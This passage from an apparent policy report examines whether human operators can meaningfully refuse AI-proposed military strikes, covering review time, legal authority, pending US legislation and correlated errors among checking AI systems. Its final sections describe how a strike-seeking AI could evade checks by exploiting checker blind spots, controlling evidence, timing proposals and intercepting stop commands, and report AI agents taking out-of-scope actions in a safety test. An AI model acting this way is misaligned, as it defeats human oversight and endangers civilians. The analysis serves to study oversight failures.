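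For refusals, even the corrected number is probably too high. Fan-out describes a workload in which demands come one after another, but several strikes can go wrong at once. If all six drones in the example need a two-minute intervention within the same three minutes, the operator can finish only one. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) addresses part of this problem with a model that tracks the operator's workload as it changes. Another option is to help the operator choose where to look. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) explores ways to compute where attention should go, because an operator who attends to an urgent task too late can cause a catastrophe. Such help saves time, but it also lets software influence which strikes the operator overlooks.

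### Sixteen Tomahawks

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain ran an experiment with a weapon that leaves plenty of time, the Tomahawk cruise missile. It has a range of more than 1,000 miles and flies more slowly than sound, so a long flight can last well over an hour. Cummings explains elsewhere that controllers could not change the course of earlier versions after launch, but they can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk in flight by sending it new GPS data.

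Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 missiles on a simulator. Participants had to reassign missiles to urgent new targets while handling other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with air traffic control, where controllers do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

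They also suggest that, more generally, performance drops markedly once people are busy about 70% of the time, which leaves 18 free minutes in every hour. A manager who looked only at efficiency might see those minutes as waste and assign more missiles, but the operator needs that time for whatever goes wrong.

The participants redirected missiles to new targets and did not have to judge whether an existing target was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that one person can safely refuse strikes by twelve missiles. An urgent new target gives the operator a reason to act, but a barracks that has become a clinic may look the same on the map as it did at launch. The safe number for refusals is therefore probably lower, though this experiment can't show by how much.

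### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account of very short reviews is Abraham (2024), *'Lavender'*, a *+972* investigation in which intelligence officers described how the Israeli army used the Lavender software to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", usually spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Another officer, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", spoke of "just a few seconds" and said that officers had done more checks at first.

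According to the officers' account in Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample and found it right in 90% of cases. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be marked by mistake. Checking that the target is male can catch only the women among them. If 90 of the 100 were men, the reviews would stop at most ten wrongful strikes.

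The army denied the story on the day it appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the army's statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". In its full response, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

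The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Officers can treat a database's output as a list of targets, and a directive to examine each target is little evidence of how long anyone spent on it. But the officers were anonymous, and *+972* shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the two outlets' reports do not independently corroborate each other. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel's use of AI seems to have been more about speed than accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

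If the officers' account is right, physical constraints had little to do with the 20 seconds. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another reported system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked person returned home, often to their family. Someone who has come home for the night will usually stay for hours, which is long enough to find out who else is in the building. The hurry seems to have come from superiors, who were "always pressuring us" for more targets, according to one officer in Ynetnews.

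### Ten minutes for each of a thousand targets

Simple arithmetic shows how many people longer reviews would require. Suppose an armed force wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the number US forces struck on the day of the Minab school strike, and one person reviews each target for ten minutes. The reviews would take about 167 person-hours, so the force would need seven posts staffed round the clock, or 14 people working twelve-hour shifts. If nobody is to be busy more than 70% of the time, it would need ten posts and 20 people.

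This is a small number of people for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day. The same 167 hours would cover 30,000 reviews of 20 seconds each, so a force with a fixed staff has to choose between many targets and careful reviews.

An opinion piece in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram claims that a staff of roughly 20 used Maven to generate those targets. It may have taken that figure from the US Army corps that used Maven with 20 people. If the figure is right, 20 people on twelve-hour shifts had a combined total of more than 14 minutes per target. They certainly had other work, so this doesn't show that anyone had 14 minutes to spare, but it does suggest that staff numbers alone would not have ruled out a proper review.

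Planners can also start early when the targets are fixed and they choose the date of the attack. Spread over the preceding 30 days, the 167 hours come to about five and a half hours a day, less than one full-time job. Someone would still have to check the targets again shortly before launch in case anything had changed.

So when a commander claims that there was no time to review a list of fixed targets, the likelier explanation is that nobody assigned enough people to the job. The calculation does leave out some real difficulties, though:

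- Skill. The reviewers must be able to read imagery and intelligence and know what the law allows. An armed force can't train such people in the week before a war.
- Access to evidence. As in Minab, more time does little for reviewers whose file is out of date.
- Uneven demand. Seven posts can review 42 targets an hour. If 200 proposals arrive at once, the last one waits almost five hours.
- Targets that move. More reviewers can review more targets in a day, but each review still takes ten minutes. If a lorry will drive away in four, it makes no difference whether seven people are on duty or seventy.

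Several people could divide the checks on the lorry, with one watching the video while another searches the records. That would save some time, though they would spend part of it telling each other what they had found.

### Does waiting for a person lose battles?

The military case for speed is strongest for targets that move or shoot. If a rocket launcher fires at a town and drives off five minutes later, a ten-minute review lets it escape and fire again, perhaps killing more civilians than a mistaken strike would have. Military planners describe combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and KTVZ, a US broadcaster, reports that whoever completes it fastest has an advantage. KTVZ quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, who says that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed required.

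Senior officials make similar arguments. Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the United States "absolutely" has to stay ahead and listed targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven had sped up targeting coordination in Central Command's region. Some who want tighter rules accept part of the argument. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that calls for urgent attention to autonomous targeting, grants that AI handles information faster than any human team can.

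But much of the time that software saves was spent on clerical work rather than judgement. In a video that KTVZ describes, Stanley said that staff used to work in eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. If that work used to take three hours and now took five minutes, a ten-minute review would bring the total to 15 minutes, still twelve times as fast as before. An armed force can therefore keep most of the time saved and still give the reviewer time to think.

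Conclusions about the launcher also don't apply well to other targets. It has just fired, so the evidence against it is strong and quick to check. A strike on a listed building can usually wait. The hardest case is a car that may be carrying a militant commander. Waiting could let the commander escape, but the video can't show who is inside, so a hurried decision has a high risk of killing the wrong people.

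Slowing down does not guarantee accuracy either. The Star-Telegram piece argues that a slower targeting cycle catches errors, and it probably does when the extra time goes into checking. But in 1999, US planners with much slower tools put the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on a target list by mistake, and an American aircraft bombed it.

Faster targeting may also change what people accept as a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that automation bias and opaque software erode a decision-maker's ability to apply the law, and that civilian protection could gradually weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. This prediction is hard to test, but it fits the account of the officers who described Lavender, who said there were more checks at the start and fewer later.

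The dispute reached the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing listed by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Central Command's position is that humans make the final decision on strikes, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* also mentions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at the hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, so none represented the armed forces or their suppliers. Their warning is still a fair answer to Central Command, because a human can make the final decision in 20 seconds without checking anything.

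The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, and AI that controls it. Which of these the AI does can depend on how much time reviewers have. Under the same written procedure, software supports the decision if reviewers have ten minutes and access to the evidence, but largely makes it for them if they have 20 seconds.

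The argument for speed is hard to rebut when the targets are incoming missiles, and it may also hold against large numbers of attacking drones. But an armed force that lets its weapons fire faster than a person can review each target should stop claiming that the supervisor could have refused each shot.

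## Who may stop a strike, and what happens to those who do?

An operator who has noticed a mistake in time still has to stop the strike, which armed forces usually treat as a question of authority. That word covers four different things:

- A legal right or duty to refuse. The law allows or obliges soldiers to disobey certain orders.
- Permission under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may attack and who decides. They may let an operator call off a strike without asking anyone, or reserve that decision for a commander.
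- A control that works, such as an abort button whose signal reaches the weapon.
- Protection from punishment, whether a court martial or something less formal, such as a poor appraisal.

An operator can have any one of these and lack the other three.

| The operator has only | Example |
|---|---|
| A legal duty | A commander orders an analyst to confirm a strike on a hospital full of patients. The analyst must refuse, but cannot call off the missile crew and may face a court martial before anyone accepts that the order was illegal. |
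| Permission | Orders let a supervisor abort a lawful strike if civilians come near. Enemy jamming blocks the signal, and supervisors who abort often are passed over for promotion. |
| A working control | A technician can switch off a missile battery from a maintenance console, but has no permission to do so during a lawful attack and would face punishment. |
| Protection | A clerk reports doubts about a lawful strike to an inspector, and a rule forbids reprisals. The clerk cannot stop the strike, and the inspector reads the report a week later. |

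Only the working control stops a weapon directly, but the other three affect whether anyone uses it and whether the refusal lasts. Fear of punishment makes an operator less likely to send a stop command, and weak permission makes it easier for a commander to give the strike to someone else.

### The duty to disobey

Under Rule 154 of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary international humanitarian law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under Rule 155, obeying an order does not excuse a subordinate who knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

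Articles 90 and 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice make it an offence to disobey a lawful order, so refusing an unlawful one is not an offence. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own risk. This inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

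| The order is | If the operator obeys | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | May be guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Usually has a defence | No offence, but a judge has to agree that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | May be guilty of a crime | Has done what the law requires |

In the first two rows, obeying is the safer choice, so an operator who suspects something is wrong but can't prove it has a legal reason to go ahead.

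There are good reasons for the law to presume that orders are lawful. Most are, an army could not function if every soldier waited for a legal ruling, and a junior soldier often sees only part of the situation. The presumption also protects soldiers, because it would be harsh to convict someone for failing to spot a legal defect that their commander's lawyers had missed. But the law gives refusal the least support in doubtful cases, where an operator's second look is most useful.

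### Why "manifestly" covers so few strikes

The classic cases of manifest illegality involve killing at close range. In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim who were returning from work, unaware of a new curfew. The court that convicted the policemen described a manifestly unlawful order as one with a black flag flying over it. American courts likewise rejected a defence of obedience from William Calley, who was convicted over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, because any person of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unresisting villagers was illegal.

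An operator may see only an aerial image of a building, the label "barracks" and a confidence score. If the building is now a clinic, nothing on the screen shows that the strike would be wrong.

An order to strike the clinic may be lawful if the commander reasonably believes it is a barracks, because courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time. After the Second World War, a US tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wantonly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that military necessity required it. So an operator who refuses, and turns out to be right about the clinic, may still have disobeyed a lawful order.

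The duty to disobey therefore covers only one of the three ways a strike can be wrong, an attack that the law forbids, and only when the illegality is obvious. It does little to prevent strikes on misidentified targets or strikes based on forged orders that look lawful.

Even with clear video, people can disagree about whether a strike is lawful. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Yet members of Congress who watched the same video disagreed. Democrat Jim Himes described people in distress with no means of escape, while Republican Tom Cotton said he saw two people trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and considered the strike lawful.

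Rule 19 of the Red Cross study gives operators better support. It requires each side in a war to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This covers honest mistakes discovered late, and nobody has to show that the original order was illegal. But the rule binds the side as a whole and does not require a particular operator to abort the strike without asking. An armed force could comply by having the operator report the problem to a commander, who then decides. With 40 seconds left, having to wait for that decision may leave the operator unable to refuse.

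### The video of November 2025

The duty to disobey became a political fight in the United States on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress published a video telling troops and intelligence officers that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. All six had served in the armed forces or the intelligence services. They did not name a particular order. President Trump called this seditious behaviour "punishable by death".

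The Pentagon focused on Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain and the only one of the six still subject to military law. According to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Kelly with a court-martial and later with demotion and a loss of retirement pay. Kelly sued in January 2026. In February, a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the demotion, ruling that it probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech. Hegseth promised to appeal.

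The dispute also seems to have influenced legislation. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence bill that the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee sent to the full Senate in June, has a section entitled "Inapplicability to retired members of punitive articles affecting political speech".

Apart from the threats, the lawmakers' critics had a serious objection. "Illegal" covers much more than "manifestly unlawful", so a soldier who follows the video literally may refuse an order that a judge later finds lawful. The lawmakers could reply that they had only restated existing law and that soldiers are more likely to forget the duty than to overuse it. In a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty US troops by Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, about four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey unlawful orders, and 9% said they would obey any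 order. Most troops apparently knew the principle before the video appeared, and the video did not help them with the harder task of recognising an unlawful order on a screen.

The legal outcome of Kelly's case matters less to operators than it might seem, because he was defending a right to speak, and a serving operator who declines to release a weapon can't rely on freedom of speech. Kelly also had a Senate seat and good lawyers. The case is more likely to affect operators' morale, though it could raise or lower it. They may notice that the government went after a senator for describing the duty to disobey, or that a court stopped it.

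### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Rules about weapons are a separate body of law and policy, concerned mainly with the third kind of authority, a control that works. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

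Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, lists a waiver policy for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

The directive never defines "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition. US officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable up to a point, since a gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a bomb aimed at a house shouldn't have the same rule. But the phrase also leaves open whose judgement counts and when. Judgement that engineers and planners exercised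 a year earlier might be enough, even if the person at the console can do very little. The meaning of "autonomous weapons" is also unsettled, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on it.

The directive's definition of a supervised weapon has a similar gap. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", wording repeated in a 2026 U.S. Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand. This standard concerns overall damage, so a supervisor who could shut down a battery only after its first wrongful shot might well meet it, even though they could not have refused the shot that hit the first victims.

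The directive gives more protection to the stop control than to the operator who uses it. Its requirements cover design, testing and approval, but they do not bar a commander from reversing an operator's abort a minute later or giving that operator a bad appraisal.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress tried to turn parts of the directive into law in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft, completed on 10 June, would require systems that operators can supervise, with methods for intervention or termination, fail-safes that allow manual control, and adequate monitoring data. The armed forces would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets. The committee mostly followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but took substantial parts from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S.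 Senate, 2026), which Mark Kelly sponsored.

These clauses would help an operator who wants to refuse, because monitoring data would give them better information and a method of termination would give them control. A statute is also harder to weaken than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the draft keeps the policy's vague central phrase. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Enforcement could also be weak, because the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office responsible for these systems.

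The records could help an operator who refuses by showing that the refusal had good grounds, or hurt the operator by letting a commander rank who refuses most often. The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses. If officials counted a correct refusal as a near miss and investigated it, the armed force would learn which refusals were right, which it usually never finds out.

Under the draft, a system's design must let "commanders and operators" exercise ultimate human responsibility, which works as long as they agree. If the operator aborts an attack and the commander restarts it, a human is still ultimately responsible, so the system meets the requirement even though the operator's refusal has failed.

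Senator Adam Schiff's competing bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would resolve this conflict in the commander's favour by giving a "designated commander" "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and may be far from the console. The arrangement makes it clear whom to hold accountable, which is one of the bill's main purposes, but it does not make an operator's refusal final.

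The Schiff bill comes closer than the committee's draft to meeting the conditions for refusal. It would require systems to report the quality and sufficiency of their data to operators in real time or near real time. Tests "may", but need not, examine whether operators have enough time and can reject a recommendation, although most of the bill's other testing requirements are mandatory. The main requirements would not apply to software whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, even though an operator at the end of the process struggles to detect an early misidentification.

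The bill would also let personnel report concerns about AI to oversight officials without fear of reprisal, but reporting a strike is different from refusing it. Oddly, confidentiality would not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant to deny confidentiality to people who commit misconduct, but the wording could also make someone who reports an illegal strike fear losing confidentiality.

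US law treats reporting wrongdoing differently from refusing an order. The main whistleblower statute for the armed forces protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress, inspectors or their superiors. A separate statute protects most civilian federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, though it excludes the main intelligence agencies. A uniformed operator who refuses a strike and explains why may therefore be protected for the explanation but not for the refusal.

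The committee's clauses may not become law. On 14 July, a Senate motion to open debate on the bill failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on the autonomy of unmanned ships, but none on human oversight of force. The Senate's clauses may still appear later in the text, since the committee had placed them much later in its own bill, in sections 1647 and 1653. Even if the clauses became law unchanged, the requirements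 that the Arms Control Association describes would not stop a commander from punishing an operator who used the stop control.

### The Geneva conference

International rules are further off. A UN conference in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so some major military powers were able to block the mandate by opposing it, as the legal news service Jurist explains. The 128 parties instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding.

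The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

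A treaty could help operators by requiring states to build weapons that a person can stop. It would probably do little for those who refuse, for two reasons. Discipline is a domestic matter, so each state would still decide what happens to a soldier who stopped a strike. And the UN guidance that Jurist cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If an officer has 20 seconds to approve each name on a list, that approval is a human intervention, so the system falls outside the definition.

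### Protecting people who refuse by mistake

A rule that protected only correct refusals would leave most refusals open to punishment. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 49 of the operator's 59 refusals were mistakes. If the operator expects to be punished for mistaken refusals, they will probably not make some of the ten correct ones either.

Armed forces already accept mistaken stops in training. On US Army firing ranges, anyone of any rank who sees something dangerous may call a cease-fire, and everyone stops shooting. If the person was wrong, the unit loses a few minutes. Mistakenly refusing to strike a fixed building often does about as little harm, but mistakenly refusing to strike a rocket launcher may lead to deaths. A sensible rule could therefore protect every good-faith refusal of a strike that can wait, and give operators less room to refuse when the target is urgent.

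Protecting operators who refuse also has drawbacks. Some might refuse out of fear or laziness, or to sabotage the mission, and it is hard to prove that they acted in bad faith. A commander could offer retraining or a different job to an operator who refuses far too often. But a transfer can also be a quiet punishment, and it removes the person most willing to object. Laws against reprisals are hard to enforce in these cases because a commander can nearly always find another reason for the transfer.

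### Do people use the authority they have?

Drone crews have sometimes declined strikes, but experiments suggest two reasons why people with the authority to refuse might not use it.

Orders seem to weaken people's sense that their actions are their own. Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested this in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Participants worked in pairs, and one could earn a small sum by pressing a key that took money from the other or gave them a painful electric shock. In some rounds the participant chose freely, and in others an experimenter gave the order. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and the participant estimated the delay. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily than when someone else moves their finger.

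Participants judged the delay longer when they acted under orders than when they chose freely, which suggests that obeying felt more like a passive movement. Brain recordings also showed a weaker response to the tone. This evidence is indirect, because researchers disagree about how far judgements of time measure a sense of agency, and the experiment was not designed to test who would refuse. Still, the results suggest that people who say they felt less responsible because they were following orders are not always making excuses.

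In a later study of military personnel (2020), Caspar and colleagues found that junior cadets and privates had a reduced sense of agency even when they chose freely, while more experienced officer cadets had a stronger one. The study compared separate groups at one point in time, so they may have differed before training. If training explains the gap, it matters that armed forces often put junior personnel at consoles.

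The other reason is that a choice may feel empty. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each participant watched a 40-second video and then had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

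Participants who had only one available action when overseeing the drone felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had done less to cause it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. However, the single-action group made better decisions than any other group and was the only one in which safety improved.

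Participants rarely rejected every option. The group results add up to 50 such rejections, although Faas and colleagues give 44 in their discussion, and the rate is below 2% with either figure. This does not show that operators almost never refuse strikes. In nine rounds the AI system had left a correct action available, so rejecting everything was the wrong answer, and in the tenth, rejecting everything could not save the drone. An operator who rejects a strike, however, may save the people at the target. The drone in the experiment also carried parcels, and nobody gave the participants orders.

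The finding about responsibility is more useful for weapons, because operators can have a reject button and still feel that they have no choice. If a commander overrules every refusal or punishes operators who refuse, they are probably in much the same position as a participant with only one available action.

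## Can the operator check a machine that supplies the evidence, or that wants the strike?

An operator with enough time and authority still needs something to check a proposal against. If the system that proposed the strike also supplies the video, the file and the confidence score, the operator may only be checking the system's proposal against its other outputs. This is a weak way to catch a machine's mistakes, and it may not work at all if the machine is trying to bring about the strike.

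### When the check shares the machine's mistakes

Suppose targeting software is wrong about 1% of its targets. Someone checks every target against separate evidence and misses 10% of the software's errors. The share of targets that are wrong and still get through is

1% × 10% = 0.1%

or 100 in every 100,000. If the person checks against the software's own data instead, nearly the whole 1% can get through, because a false file agrees with itself. The 10% is the chance that the check misses an error when the software has made one. A reviewer who is right about 90% of all targets may still miss nearly every one of the software's errors if both rely on the same database.

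Most real checks share some sources with the software. Let *s* be the share of the software's errors that come from a shared source, and suppose that the check never catches those but still misses only 10% of the rest. Then

share that gets through = 1% × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 10%)

A second check of the same quality does not reduce the shared errors, but it reduces the 10% to 1% if its other misses are unrelated to those of the first.

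| Share of errors from a shared source | Wrong targets that pass one check, per 100,000 | Wrong targets that pass two checks, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 280 | 208 |
| 50% | 550 | 505 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a fifth of the errors are shared, more checks cannot bring the figure below 200. An armed force would then do better to spend its money on a different source of evidence than on a third reviewer.

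The school in Minab fits this pattern. A second analyst who opened the same database would have repeated the first one's mistake, while the satellite images were a separate source. It can be hard to tell which sources are separate, since two reports from different agencies may both come from one informant.

### What Petrov had to go on

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information, though he was not at all certain of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). Investigators eventually traced the alarm to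 a single satellite, Cosmos 1382.

Petrov later gave several grounds for the decision, and they depended on the warning system to different degrees:

- Five missiles were too few. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives this as his main reason, since he expected a real attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. The number five came from the warning system. The expectation came from outside it, because Petrov had heard in many briefings that an attack would be massive, as Russia Matters recounts.
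- He doubted the satellite technology. This was knowledge about the system that he had before the alarm.
- Ground radar showed no missiles. Only this ground was separate evidence about what was in the sky that night.

The radar was more reliable than the satellites, but it could detect missiles only well after launch. For the first few minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection meant little. Its readings became good evidence only as the time for a decision ran out. Independent evidence often comes late like this, because a second sensor may have to wait for a better view or travel to the target.

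Petrov's main reason would have been useless against deliberate deception. A system trying to start a war, with access to the same briefings, could have displayed hundreds of missiles. His general doubts might not have helped either, since a deceptive system could have worked perfectly for years beforehand. The radar would still have been useful if its readings reached the bunker by a route the warning system did not control.

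Petrov told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war. He had to decide how reliable the computer's information was, though people often tell the story as one of conscience. He was right, but an officer who overrules the machine at 50/50 odds will sometimes be wrong. His case is a good example of how outside evidence can help an operator check a machine, but it is weak evidence that other officers would have done the same.

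### Using one AI to check another

After Minab, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. How much this helps depends on whether the second program makes the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes among more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger dataset of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

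Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. An armed force that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it would from two mediocre ones.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of the first model's mistakes that a second would miss. Suppose the second model errs on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. It would then repeat the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, or 30% of the first model's mistakes. On the other 70% the two answers would differ, which would alert anyone who compared them. But targeting questions often have only two possible answers, such as whether a building is military or civilian. Two models that are both wrong about such a question always agree, so the second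 would miss 50% of the first one's mistakes.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of language models that evaluate text and found that nine of them were worth about two independent votes. The best single model did better than the panel, because the weaker, redundant votes diluted its judgement. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, then

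effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 2.0. With a thousand judges it is still only 2.3.

A different kind of program may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judgement models and found that the two kinds tended to make errors on the same cases. All of these studies used text, and some of the agreement may come from ambiguous or faulty questions. Image recognition software that works from radar and a language model that works from written reports might share fewer errors, but someone would have to measure that on real targets before relying on it.

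### If the system wants the strike

The machine considered so far makes mistakes without trying to deceive the operator. But an AI that seeks control may want the strike, meaning that it acts to bring the strike about and adapts when something gets in the way. It can do this without being conscious or bearing anyone ill will.

The earlier calculation, which multiplied 1% by 10%, fails for such a system because it assumes that errors are equally likely whether or not the check would catch them. A system that has learned what its checkers miss could make false proposals only in those cases, and a check that caught 90% of errors in tests would then catch none of them. A long record of accuracy offers little reassurance, because a system that wants one particular strike has good reason to be right about all the others.

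Each of the five conditions for refusal can fail in a way that an honest machine would produce only by accident.

Accurate information is not enough to let the operator check a strike if the system controls which information they see. The operator may see a consistent file in which the target looks lawful. Studying it further could make them more confident, since every document they open comes from the same source. Automation bias would make the operator easier to mislead, but even a sceptical operator can't detect a contradiction without seeing the conflicting evidence.

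If the system also decides when proposals arrive, it affects how busy the operator is and how long they have to judge the crucial one. The operator would notice only an ordinary busy shift, and the records would probably look ordinary too.

Authority fails if the operator obeys a forged order that looks lawful. A commander can also be deceived about why the operator refused, and may then overrule the refusal in good faith, believing that a nervous operator has held up an urgent and well-supported strike.

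Independence fails most directly when the stop command passes through the system. The operator might press the button, see a confirmation on the screen and find out hours later that the weapon had hit.

Having a mix of operators is no protection if the system influences who gets the task. A unit may have several sceptics, but they can't refuse a strike that goes to a more compliant colleague.

An AI seeking control of a strike would not need to defeat all five conditions. If it controls the operator's information well enough, the operator will approve the strike willingly and never use the stop button. But an operator with one truthful outside source, enough time to consult it and a working stop control could refuse even if the system ran everything else, as long as nobody then gave the strike to someone else.

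### Is such a system possible?

No published evidence shows an AI system trying to bring about a military strike. There is evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities this would require, including the ability to deceive real people.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on tests in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking challenge. According to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside its intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, involved such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting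 incident* (2026).

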